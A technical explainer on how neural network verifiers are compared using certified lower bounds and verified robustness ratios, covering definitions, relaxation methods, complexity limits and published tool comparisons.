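# Certified lower bounds and verified robustness ratios as measures of neural network verifiers

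## The two measures and the question they answer

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves properly on every input in some region. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which can assign a different label to a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. It can show that a network is fragile, but if it finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. A verifier tries to prove that none exists within a stated distance of the original picture.

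*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) collects 39 published verification methods. Developers mostly compare verifiers by two numbers. The certified lower bound is the largest distance from an input within which the tool can prove that the label holds, averaged over a sample of inputs. The verified robustness ratio is the fraction of inputs for which the tool completes the proof at a distance fixed beforehand. Researchers also use both numbers to describe networks, and failing to separate the two uses causes a good deal of confusion.

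### Small changes and safe labels

A classifier f with m classes receives an image x as a list of n numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and computes m scores, f₁(x) to fₘ(x). The label is the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits that much of this field uses for experiments, n is 784 and m is 10.

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. The ε-ball around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the perturbation size, and the double bars stand for a norm, which reduces a list of pixel changes to one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes (strictly it isn't a norm, but it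 is treated as one in this field). The three can give very different sizes for the same change. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1 in all three.

An ε can be interpreted only if the norm and the pixel scale are known. An ε of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Most of the literature on verifiers uses the ℓ∞ norm. A smaller choice is whether the ball includes points that are not valid images. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) restricts the ball to points with every pixel between 0 and 1, which leaves the verifier slightly less to prove.

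A network is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if every image in the ball receives the same label as x. Verifiers work with this condition in the form of a margin. If c is the label of x, then

margin(x′) = f_c(x′) − (the highest score at x′ among all classes other than c)

and local robustness holds exactly when the margin stays above zero throughout the ball. With ten classes, nine score differences have to stay positive everywhere, while a single bad x′ against a single rival class sinks the claim. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give the example of a photograph of a dog. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 lies another picture, still plainly a dog to a human eye, which the network scores at 0.16 for "dog" and 0.62 for "automobile". The network is not locally robust there at ε = 0.05.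 It may well be at 0.01.

Choosing ε takes judgement. Meng and colleagues note that if ε is negligible, the verdict may not reflect how robust the network is, and that if ε is very large, the altered image can differ so much from the original that a new label is reasonable.

### Verified, violated, unknown

Given a network, an input, a norm and an ε, a verifier returns "verified", "violated" (with a counterexample) or "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these answers as 1, −1 and 0. Tools compete almost entirely on how rarely they return "unknown", because if no tool ever returned it and none made mistakes, they would all get the same score.

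Finding the smallest margin in the ball is hard. For networks built from ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero), the verification question is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many tools therefore use a relaxation. They replace each nonlinear function in the network with simpler bounds that contain it, typically one straight line above and one below, and then compute a range for each output. This range always contains the true range but is usually wider.

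*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a toy network with two inputs and two outputs. The first output truly ranges from 0.127 to 0.392, but the relaxation gives a range of 0.039 to 0.495, which is 72% wider. The proof still succeeds because the second output never rises above −0.746 even in the relaxed calculation, so the first output is always larger. As the ball grows, the two computed ranges will eventually overlap. The tool then cannot determine whether the overlap is real or caused by its loose bounds, so it returns "unknown".

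Two words describe what one can expect from a verifier. A sound verifier never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. Relaxation preserves soundness, since a margin that stays positive over too wide a range also stays positive over the true one. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time and memory, and here relaxation on its own falls short: some inputs are perfectly robust and the tool can't prove it. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call these inputs false negatives. The line between complete and incomplete is less sharp in practice than on paper, because, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. (There is a softer notion of soundness as well. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, admit probabilistic verifiers, which may miss a counterexample with some small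 probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.)

### A distance and a share

With that in place the definitions are short. The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is

d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ among all x′ whose label differs from that of x.

No tool appears in this formula. It is a fact about the network, whether or not anybody can compute it. The certified lower bound does depend on a tool, T:

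b_T(x) = the largest ε at which T returns "verified" for x.

If T is sound, b_T(x) can never exceed d(x). Tool comparisons usually report the average certified lower bound, the sum of b_T(x) over a sample of inputs divided by the number of inputs. The verified robustness ratio starts from a fixed ε instead:

R_T(ε) = (correctly classified inputs that T verifies at ε) ÷ (all correctly classified inputs).

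An attack that finds a counterexample at distance u shows that d(x) is at most u. The true value therefore lies between b_T(x) and u, and the difference between these bounds is the verification gap. This gap can be large. On 100 samples from a regression task built on MNIST digits, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) found attack radii that averaged 3.4 times the certified radii.

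The literature uses "certified lower bound" more loosely than this. Zhang and colleagues use the term for any ε at which local robustness holds. By that definition, if 0.02 is a certified lower bound for an input, so is every smaller positive ε, though they add that a larger bound means a more precise result. Wu and colleagues use it for the largest ε at which *the network is robust*, which is the minimum distortion d(x), apart from whether the boundary point counts. They describe it as a metric for both the robustness of networks and the precision of verification methods, but it can't measure the second, since changing the method doesn't change d(x). *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same tool, repeats the definition. Its experimental section then describes the bound as the largest ε within which all input images keep their correct label,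 which taken literally would be the minimum over the sample, but reports an average over 100 images.

The tables in all three papers report the same quantity, b_T(x) averaged over inputs, so none of this invalidates the results. But a reader who takes the definition literally could mistake a tool's 0.058 for the distance at which the network starts to fail.

### Other names, and what goes in the denominator

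"Certified radius" is a common synonym of certified lower bound. "Critical ε" has a slightly different meaning. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues define it as the largest perturbation at which the class provably stays correct and beyond which some perturbation provably changes it. This definition bounds the distance from both sides, so critical ε is meant to equal d(x). They compute it with a complete verifier, but they test ε at discrete steps and some runs exhaust their time or memory, so in practice a gap remains between the two bounds. They also list "adversarial radius", "adversarial result" and "maximum perturbation bound" as names that other authors use for the same idea.

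The names for the share are more confusing. Robust accuracy, as usually defined (Bosman and colleagues cite this definition), is the percentage of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. Like d(x), it is a property of the network. Tjeng and colleagues call it adversarial accuracy. Verified accuracy, or certified accuracy, is the part of it that a given tool can prove. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) calls this "certified robustness". *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* (2023) reports the complement, the percentage of images not verified, as "verified error". The 2020 paper also uses "verified error", but for the fraction of the *training* set on which correctly classified examples turn into adversarial ones.

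Verified accuracy and the verified robustness ratio both count the correctly classified images that a tool verifies. Verified accuracy divides that count by all test images, while the ratio divides it by only the images the network classifies correctly. Suppose a test set has 100 images, the network classifies 90 correctly, and the tool verifies 63 of those. The verified robustness ratio is 63/90, or 70%, and the verified accuracy is 63/100, or 63%. Verified accuracy equals the ratio multiplied by ordinary accuracy, so anyone who knows the accuracy on the same images can convert one into the other. Papers do not always state which denominator they use. Xue and colleagues, for example, define the verified robustness ratio as the ratio of pictures that the network can classify correctly at a fixed ε, without specifying whether the total includes pictures the network misclassified before any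 perturbation.

The choice of denominator hardly matters when comparing two tools on one network, because both scores are divided by the same number. The ranking of the tools and any relative improvement stay the same. The choice can matter a great deal when comparing two networks. Suppose a second network classifies only 70 of the 100 images correctly, and the tool verifies 56 of them. Its ratio is 80%, against 70% for the network above, so it looks more robust. Its verified accuracy is 56%, against 63%, so it looks less robust. Both results are correct because the second network classifies fewer images correctly, but the tool verifies a larger share of those it gets right.

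The average certified lower bound also has a denominator problem, because it depends on how misclassified images are counted. Tjeng and colleagues define minimum distortion relative to the true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong has a minimum distortion of zero and lowers the mean. If the reference is instead the label the network assigned, the same image has a positive minimum distortion, because sufficiently small perturbations don't change the network's wrong answer. A third option is to leave such images out, as Bosman and colleagues do in their main analysis.

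### Where the pair came from

Around 2016, a typical way to show that a network had become more robust was to attack it, train it further on the resulting adversarial examples, and run the same attack again. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, objected that the network might only have learned to resist that one attack. In their own experiment, a network fine-tuned on examples from an older attack, L-BFGS, looked more robust when measured with L-BFGS but not when measured with their own method.

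They wanted a measure that didn't lean on a particular attack. They began with pointwise robustness, ρ(x), which is the minimum adversarial distortion in the ℓ∞ norm under another name, and built two statistics on it:

adversarial frequency, φ(ε) = the probability that ρ(x) ≤ ε

adversarial severity, μ(ε) = the average of ρ(x) over those inputs for which ρ(x) ≤ ε

The frequency and severity measures used by Bastani and colleagues are recognisably an early version of the same pair. Frequency is one minus the share of inputs that are robust at a fixed ε. Severity is an average distance over only the inputs that fail, and a smaller value means worse failures. Bastani and colleagues set a threshold of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.078 on the unit scale) and held that robustness beyond it was of no interest. The average certified lower bound has no such cut-off, so inputs that are safe far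 beyond any ε of interest still raise it. They thought frequency was typically more important, and used severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

Finding ρ(x) exactly was intractable, so they searched only the region around x in which the network acts as a single linear function and, to save time, only for the class with the second-highest score. Any adversarial example this search finds is real, but a nearer one may lie outside the region. The result is therefore an upper bound on the true distance and can make the network look more robust than it is, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). That paper formally defined the minimum distortion and its lower and upper bounds, and proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates a lower bound from sampled gradients. Because the estimate can exceed the true minimum distortion,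 CLEVER is not a certified lower bound.

Several of the same authors filled that gap within the year. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) sought a lower bound that was proven, nontrivial, and computable in a reasonable time (zero is always a valid lower bound, but it is useless). Their algorithms, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, produced bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact distortion on networks small enough for the exact tool Reluplex to handle, and ran more than 10,000 times faster. The speed mattered because exact tools could take hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. *PROVEN* (2018) gives this failure to scale as the reason for turning to certified lower bounds as a measure of robustness.

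### Measuring a network, measuring a tool

Tjeng and colleagues presented the mean minimum distortion and the adversarial accuracy together, and wrote that an increase in either indicates an improvement in robustness. They meant the network's robustness, which was reasonable because their verifier was complete. For one MNIST classifier at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe. Any other sound and complete tool must produce the same 4.38% if it runs to the end, so the figure does not depend on which of these tools is used.

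Incomplete tools do leave a trace. For a sound tool one can write

b_T(x) = d(x) − s_T(x)

where s_T(x), the slack, is the stretch of true robustness that the tool fails to prove. Now hold the network and the inputs fixed and compare tools A and B. The minimum distortion is the same for both and cancels, which leaves b_A(x) − b_B(x) = s_B(x) − s_A(x). The difference is entirely about the tools, at least on that network. This is why a quantity that sounds like a property of networks can serve to rank verifiers.

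The cancellation fails when we use one tool to compare two networks. The difference between the two bounds is the difference in true distortion minus the difference in slack, and the slack often clearly differs between networks. Maleki and Adibi note that a network's verified accuracy can drop simply because developers trained it against one kind of bound and evaluated it with another. Li and colleagues observe that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for networks trained to resist attacks, although complete verifiers can show that such networks are highly robust when they are small enough to check. A low score from an incomplete verifier may therefore mean that the network is fragile, or that it is robust but hard to verify.

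The share of inputs that a tool verifies also depends on both the network and the tool, because it equals the truly robust share minus the share that is robust but unproved. In an example from Maleki and Adibi, a verifier based on semidefinite programming certified 22% of inputs on its own and 36% when combined with one that needs less computation. Both results were for the same network, whose known upper limit was 48%.

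In Zhang and colleagues' tables, the average bounds from three tools on one eight-layer MNIST network ranged from 0.0685 to 0.0882, while the averages from a single tool, DeepCert, ranged from 0.0061 to 0.0878 across their MNIST networks. Changing the network can therefore change the average far more than changing the tool does, so averages from different papers are almost useless for comparing tools unless the networks match. To match, the networks must have the same trained weights. Two copies of one architecture trained from different random seeds count as different networks, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how much their certified robustness can differ.

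## What theory says about the two measures

### How a tool computes a bound

A tool based on relaxation handles the whole ball of allowed images at once, working through the network layer by layer and computing a range for each neuron. The simplest version uses plain intervals. Every pixel lies within ε of its original value, so the tool computes a lower bound on a weighted sum of pixels by taking the lowest value of each pixel with a positive weight and the highest value of each pixel with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u), which becomes an input to the next layer. The tool ends with a lower bound on the margin and returns "verified" if that bound is above zero.

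Intervals are cheap, but they ignore how neurons vary together. Take a network with a single input x, and ask how far x can move from 0 before the label changes. Let the margin be

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which equals 1 − |x|, so the minimum adversarial distortion is 1. For x between −ε and ε, each of the two neurons ranges from 0 to ε. Interval arithmetic therefore gives 1 − 2ε as the lower bound on the margin and certifies only ε below 0.5. It has allowed for a case that cannot happen, in which x equals ε and −ε at the same time.

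Linear bounds avoid this mistake because they keep each neuron tied to x. When z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line between its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

With l = −ε and u = ε, this gives (x + ε)/2 for the first neuron and (ε − x)/2 for the second. The x terms cancel, so the sum is ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − ε, and the tool certifies every ε below 1, which is the true limit.

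A neuron that adds to the margin needs a line below it, and here the tool has a choice. Suppose a second network has two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and its margin is

1 − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x)

This simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x), so the true distance is again 1. A tool that bounds the two terms separately misses the simplification. The upper line turns the first term into −(x + ε). For the second term, any line y = αx with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, and the result depends on α:

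- With y = 0, the margin's lower bound is 1 − 2ε, and the tool certifies ε below 0.5.
- With y = x/2, it is 1 − 1.5ε, and the tool certifies ε below 0.67.
- With y = x, it is 1 − ε, and the tool certifies ε below 1.

The line y = 0 can be better than y = x. If the margin is 1 + ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(−x), the true distance is 0.5. A verifier that uses y = 0 certifies everything up to that distance, but one that uses y = x certifies only up to 0.33.

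*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) fits published tools into one framework and shows that they differ in their choice of lower line. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use a lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example, that lower line is y = x/2. CROWN and DeepPoly don't require the lines to be parallel, and they get better results.

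On a full network, Fast-Lin first separates the neurons that stay on or stay off throughout the ball from the unstable ones, which can be either. Only the unstable neurons need relaxation, and each gets a pair of lines. The tool combines these lines through the layers to get two linear functions of the pixels, one below the score and one above it. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula. For the ℓ∞ norm, it is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Weng and colleagues put the computation per layer close to that of running the network forwards. They also note that bounding the difference between two scores as a single output can give a better bound than bounding each score separately.

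A verifier computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, so looseness accumulates. On MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report average ℓ∞ bounds of 0.031, 0.022 and 0.008 for two, three and four layers. The average distances at which attacks succeeded changed little (0.129, 0.148 and 0.130), so the ratio of attack distance to bound grew from about 4 to about 16. Attacks only give upper limits on the true minimum distance, so some of the drop in the bounds could reflect a real loss of robustness, but most of it probably comes from the verifier.

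### Searching for the largest ε

The calculation so far gives an answer at one ε, which is all that the verified robustness ratio needs. The certified lower bound is the largest ε that the tool can verify, and there is no formula for it because the ranges of the hidden neurons change with ε. Most tools find it by binary search. They start with an ε known to be safe, such as zero, and one that is too large, then test the midpoint. If the tool returns "verified", the midpoint becomes the new safe value. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end. Ten tests narrow a range of 0.5 to about 0.0005.

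Tjeng and colleagues point out that the same procedure finds the minimum adversarial distortion if the verifier is complete. With an incomplete verifier, the upper end of the search is only an ε at which the verifier failed to prove robustness.

Binary search assumes that a tool's answers are monotone, meaning that it answers "verified" up to some ε and never beyond it. True robustness is monotone because a smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so a network that is robust at 0.05 is also robust at 0.04. A tool's answers may not be monotone, though, since a complete verifier with a time limit might finish at 0.05 but run out of time at 0.04 because its solver split the problem differently.

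A change of relaxation can have the same effect without any time limit. Shift the second network above so that its margin is

0.3 − 2ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.2)

and let x be a black pixel, which can only get brighter, so that the ball runs from 0 to ε. The true distance is 0.5. Suppose the tool chooses between the lower lines y = 0 and y = z, where z = x − 0.2, by taking whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. This rule picks y = 0 up to ε = 0.4 and y = z after that. The tool then verifies every ε below 0.35, returns "unknown" from 0.35 to 0.4, and verifies again from just above 0.4 up to 0.5.

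A binary search between 0 and 1 tests 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and settles near 0.35. A search between 0 and 0.9 starts at 0.45, which the tool verifies, and settles near 0.5. Both results are valid lower bounds, but only the second is close to the largest ε that the tool can certify. Reported averages may therefore depend slightly on where the search began. The verified robustness ratio has a similar flaw, because it counts this input as unverified at ε = 0.375 even though the tool's proof at 0.45 also covers 0.375.

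### The average is the area under the ratio curve

If the answers are monotone and the search is exact, the two measures come from the same list of numbers. An input counts as verified at ε exactly when its certified lower bound is at least ε, so

R_T(ε) = the share of inputs with b_T(x) ≥ ε

Now plot this share against ε. For a single input, the curve has height 1 from zero up to b_T(x) and height 0 afterwards, so the area under it is b_T(x). The curve for a whole sample is the average of these single-input curves, and its area is the average of their areas:

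average certified lower bound = ∫ R_T(ε) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

Both sides must use the same inputs. If the average covers all test images and counts misclassified ones as zero, it equals the area under the verified accuracy curve instead. (The points where a bound exactly equals ε make no difference to the area.)

A fixed-ε comparison reads this curve at one point, and the average adds up all of it, so the two can rank tools differently. Suppose tools A and B run on the same five correctly classified inputs:

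| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bounds | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.04 for all five |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Verified at ε = 0.03 | 40% | 100% |
| Verified at ε = 0.05 | 40% | 0% |

Tool A has the higher average bound and the higher ratio at ε = 0.05, but Tool B's ratio is clearly higher at 0.03. The area under A's curve is 0.01 × 100% + 0.08 × 40% + 0.04 × 20% = 0.05, which equals its average bound. If A's best bound rose from 0.13 to 0.33, its average would rise to 0.09, but neither ratio in the table would change.

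Each measure only loosely limits the other. The ratio at ε can be at most the average certified bound divided by ε, so an average of 0.04 allows a ratio of up to 80% at ε = 0.05. Tool B has that average but verifies no inputs at that ε. The two measures cannot rank two tools in opposite orders if one tool's curve is never below the other's. One way this happens is that one tool certifies at least as large an ε as the other on every input. Average results alone do not guarantee this, but a provably tighter relaxation does.

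*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that robust accuracy at a single preset ε is often a bad metric and that each sample's radius carries richer information. The identity supports this, since the full list of radii determines the ratio at every ε. But this is a reason to use the full list rather than the average, which discards most of that information. For example, A's bound of 0.13 is of no use to someone who needs protection against changes of up to 0.03.

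### How much of the slack is unavoidable

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the tool Reluplex with a proof that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the result. Membership in NP means that short evidence is enough to confirm a counterexample. Katz and colleagues proposed the bad input itself as the evidence, but did not show that its numbers are short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list recording whether each ReLU is on or off. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find the input quickly. The difficulty is therefore the number of on-off combinations, which doubles with each unstable neuron (one that could be either on or off). At a very small ε there may be no unstable neurons,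 and then linear bounds are exact.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether an input is robust is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness.

Verification stays hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification is coNP-complete for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. Listing every region in which the network is linear always works, but it takes time of roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers, n neurons and d inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that this running time is essentially the best possible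 in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, examined whether the hard cases depend on perfectly aligned weights by adding a small random error to every weight. Under the standard assumption that NP is not contained in BPP (the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly), no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed in this way. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

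Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the minimum distortion, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof uses the set cover problem, which is to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. In the simplest version of their construction, the network has one input per set and one hidden neuron per element, and its output turns positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. All inputs start at zero, and switching one on adds 1 to the distortion in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes). The smallest change that alters the network's answer therefore equals the size of the smallest cover. Set cover is known to be hard to approximate, so the minimum distortion is too.

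For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9, but the theorem describes growth as n increases and does not predict the factor for any particular size. It applies only to the ℓ1 norm, whereas most tool comparisons use ℓ∞. It also concerns guarantees over all networks. Fast-Lin came within a factor of two to three on small networks, but nothing guarantees a similar factor on another network, so researchers have to measure the slack for each one.

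### The convex relaxation barrier

Complexity theory limits every fast tool, and Salman and colleagues found a tighter limit for the kind that most comparisons include. If a tool relaxes each ReLU separately, the best convex shape it can use for input z and output y is a triangle, bounded below by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and above by the line between the endpoints. Fast-Lin and CROWN use only one lower line, so they do no better than the full triangle. Some other tools solve a dual problem, which approaches the same minimum from below, and Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to them.

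They then computed the limit itself by solving linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows some of their MNIST results, converted to verified accuracy. All three networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The greedy method is a fast algorithm by Wong and Kolter (2018), and the exact method is the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit. The last column is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which no method found a counterexample.

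| Training | ε | Greedy | Best triangle relaxation | Exact, one hour | Possibly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

In the first two rows, perfecting the relaxation gains about ten percentage points and leaves 45 unexplained. In the third, the training method had already made the network easy to certify, so there was little slack to remove. The certified distances show the same pattern on a much smaller sample of ten images. On MNIST, even with the best relaxation, the certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack distances for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. For networks trained for certification, the factor was below 1.5.

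The barrier applies to a class of methods that excludes, among others, semidefinite relaxations and methods that split the problem into cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier, while still handling one neuron at a time, by relaxing each neuron together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Its fast algorithm beat the strongest method possible within the original barrier.

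Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that relaxing several neurons jointly is still incomplete, even with the best possible convex description of every layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. Any convex set that contains both spike tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, although the true minimum is 1. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large.

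Mao and colleagues also proved that completeness can be recovered by dividing the input region into suitable convex pieces and bounding each one, or by rewriting the network with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged. The barrier is therefore mostly the computation required, and a comparison of two tools that omits their time budgets leaves out much of what explains the difference in their results.

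### Why a closer fit can give a smaller bound

For an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, developers can choose the upper line as well as the lower one. They long assumed that lines which fit each neuron more closely would give larger certified bounds, and some measured closeness by the area between line and curve. The second toy network gives reason to doubt this assumption. On the interval from −ε to ε, the lines y = 0, y = x/2 and y = x all leave the same area, ε²/2, between themselves and the ReLU, but they give certified bounds of 0.5, 0.67 and 1.

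Zhang and colleagues give an example where the closer fit does worse. Their network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, each of which receives values from −2 to 2. With the lines that minimise the area, the computed margin ranges from −0.079 to 6.073, so the tool cannot prove robustness. With tangents at the two ends of the curve, which fit less closely, the margin ranges from 0.177 to 5.817, so the tool can prove robustness.

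This happens because the lines are accurate in different places. The area method's upper line is 0.204z + 0.527, which gives 0.935 at z = 2, while the sigmoid's true value is 0.881. The tangent touches the curve at that point, so it has no error there. Worst cases tend to occur at the ends of a neuron's range, so a line that is accurate on average but inaccurate at the ends can make the proof fail.

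In response, Zhang and colleagues defined tightness for the network as a whole. A set of lines is network-wise tightest if it gives every output a lower bound at least as high, and an upper bound at least as low, as any other set does. They proved that such lines always give verification results at least as precise as any alternative, which follows almost directly from the definition. Finding such lines is harder, because it is a non-convex optimisation problem once there are two or more hidden layers. With one hidden layer, gradient descent is enough, and on the example above it raises the lower end of the margin to 0.307.

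The paper's second theorem shows that, for some deeper networks, choosing the best line for each neuron also gives the best result for the network. This holds when each column of the first weight matrix has entries of a single sign and all later weights are non-negative. All neurons then rise or fall together as any one input changes, so they reach their extremes at the same corners of the ball, where endpoint lines are exact. The paper's tool, NeWise, builds on this result and improved average bounds by up to 251% in the cases the theory covers.

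Most trained classifiers have both positive and negative weights, so for them endpoint lines are only a rule of thumb. The proof also compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of a rival. In a network without negative weights, these extremes occur at opposite corners of the ball, so the comparison can fail on a robust input even when both ranges are exact. Bounding the difference between the two scores, as Weng and colleagues recommend, would help, but subtracting one score from another introduces negative weights, so the theorem no longer applies.

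### Computing the distance directly

Some methods compute the minimum adversarial distortion directly instead of searching over ε. Exact methods all give the same answer when they finish, so they can be compared only by running time.

Tjeng and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer program: minimise the distance between x′ and x, subject to the label of x′ being wrong. Each unstable ReLU, with input z between l and u and output y, gets a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), along with the constraints

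y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle of the relaxation barrier. The solver recovers the exact answer by trying both a = 0 and a = 1 where necessary.

Tight values of l and u matter a great deal, because a neuron that is provably always on or always off needs no variable. Fixing ε helps to tighten them, because the tool has to consider only inputs in the ball. When Tjeng and colleagues instead computed the ranges over all valid images in a test at ε = 0.1, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. A direct minimisation starts without a fixed ball, so it can easily be harder than checking a single ε.

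*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) extends an existing verifier, Marabou, from yes-or-no questions to optimisation. The experiments compare the extended verifier, MarabouOpt, with the mixed-integer tool and with a binary search that calls Marabou repeatedly. MarabouOpt returns the optimal solution, "infeasible" or "timeout". A timeout leaves no distance to report, whereas an interrupted binary search still has the last ε it verified.

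GeoCert, the geometric method in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), gives a usable bound at every stage. A ReLU network divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and is linear within each one. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input x, lists that region's sides by their distance from x, and takes the nearest. If this side is part of the decision boundary, where the label changes, its distance is the minimum distortion and the search ends. Otherwise GeoCert crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's sides to the list, and again takes the nearest.

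For the shifted toy network, the first side is at x = 0.2, where the neurons switch on. The label does not change there, so GeoCert continues into the next region and finds the decision boundary at 0.5. At each step, the distance to the side just taken is a certified lower bound, because the algorithm has already explored everything closer. Jordan and colleagues contrast this with the usual method of checking robustness separately at different values of ε, which cannot reuse earlier work. The number of regions can still grow exponentially, so on larger networks GeoCert may have to stop early and report a true lower bound whose size depends on how long it ran.

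## Tool comparisons by average certified lower bound

Most evidence that one verifier is better than another comes from the people who built one of the two. Their experiment usually goes like this. They take several trained networks and about 100 test images, and for each network they drop the images it misclassifies. They run every tool on each remaining image, usually with a binary search over ε, and record the certified lower bound. Then they average the bounds for each tool on each network, and compute the new tool's improvement as

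(ε′ − ε) ÷ ε

where ε′ is the new tool's average and ε is the older tool's. They also report running times.

Testing all tools on the same networks and images can show which one gives tighter lower bounds on those networks, but not how far the bounds fall below the true values. The tools may rank differently on other networks.

The percentage compares two averages, so images with large bounds count for more. Suppose the old tool certifies 0.01 for one image and 0.09 for another. If a new tool doubles the first bound to 0.02, the average improves by only 10%. If it instead raises the second bound to 0.11, the average improves by 20%.

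### From Fast-Lin to CNN-Cert

Weng and colleagues reported average bounds for Fast-Lin in 2018, and CROWN extended the approach to activation functions other than ReLU in the same year. Both tools handled only fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image. Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases of CNN-Cert. When CNN-Cert and CROWN use the same lines to bound each ReLU, they return the same bounds, but CNN-Cert runs faster. Any gain in the bounds therefore has to come from better lines.

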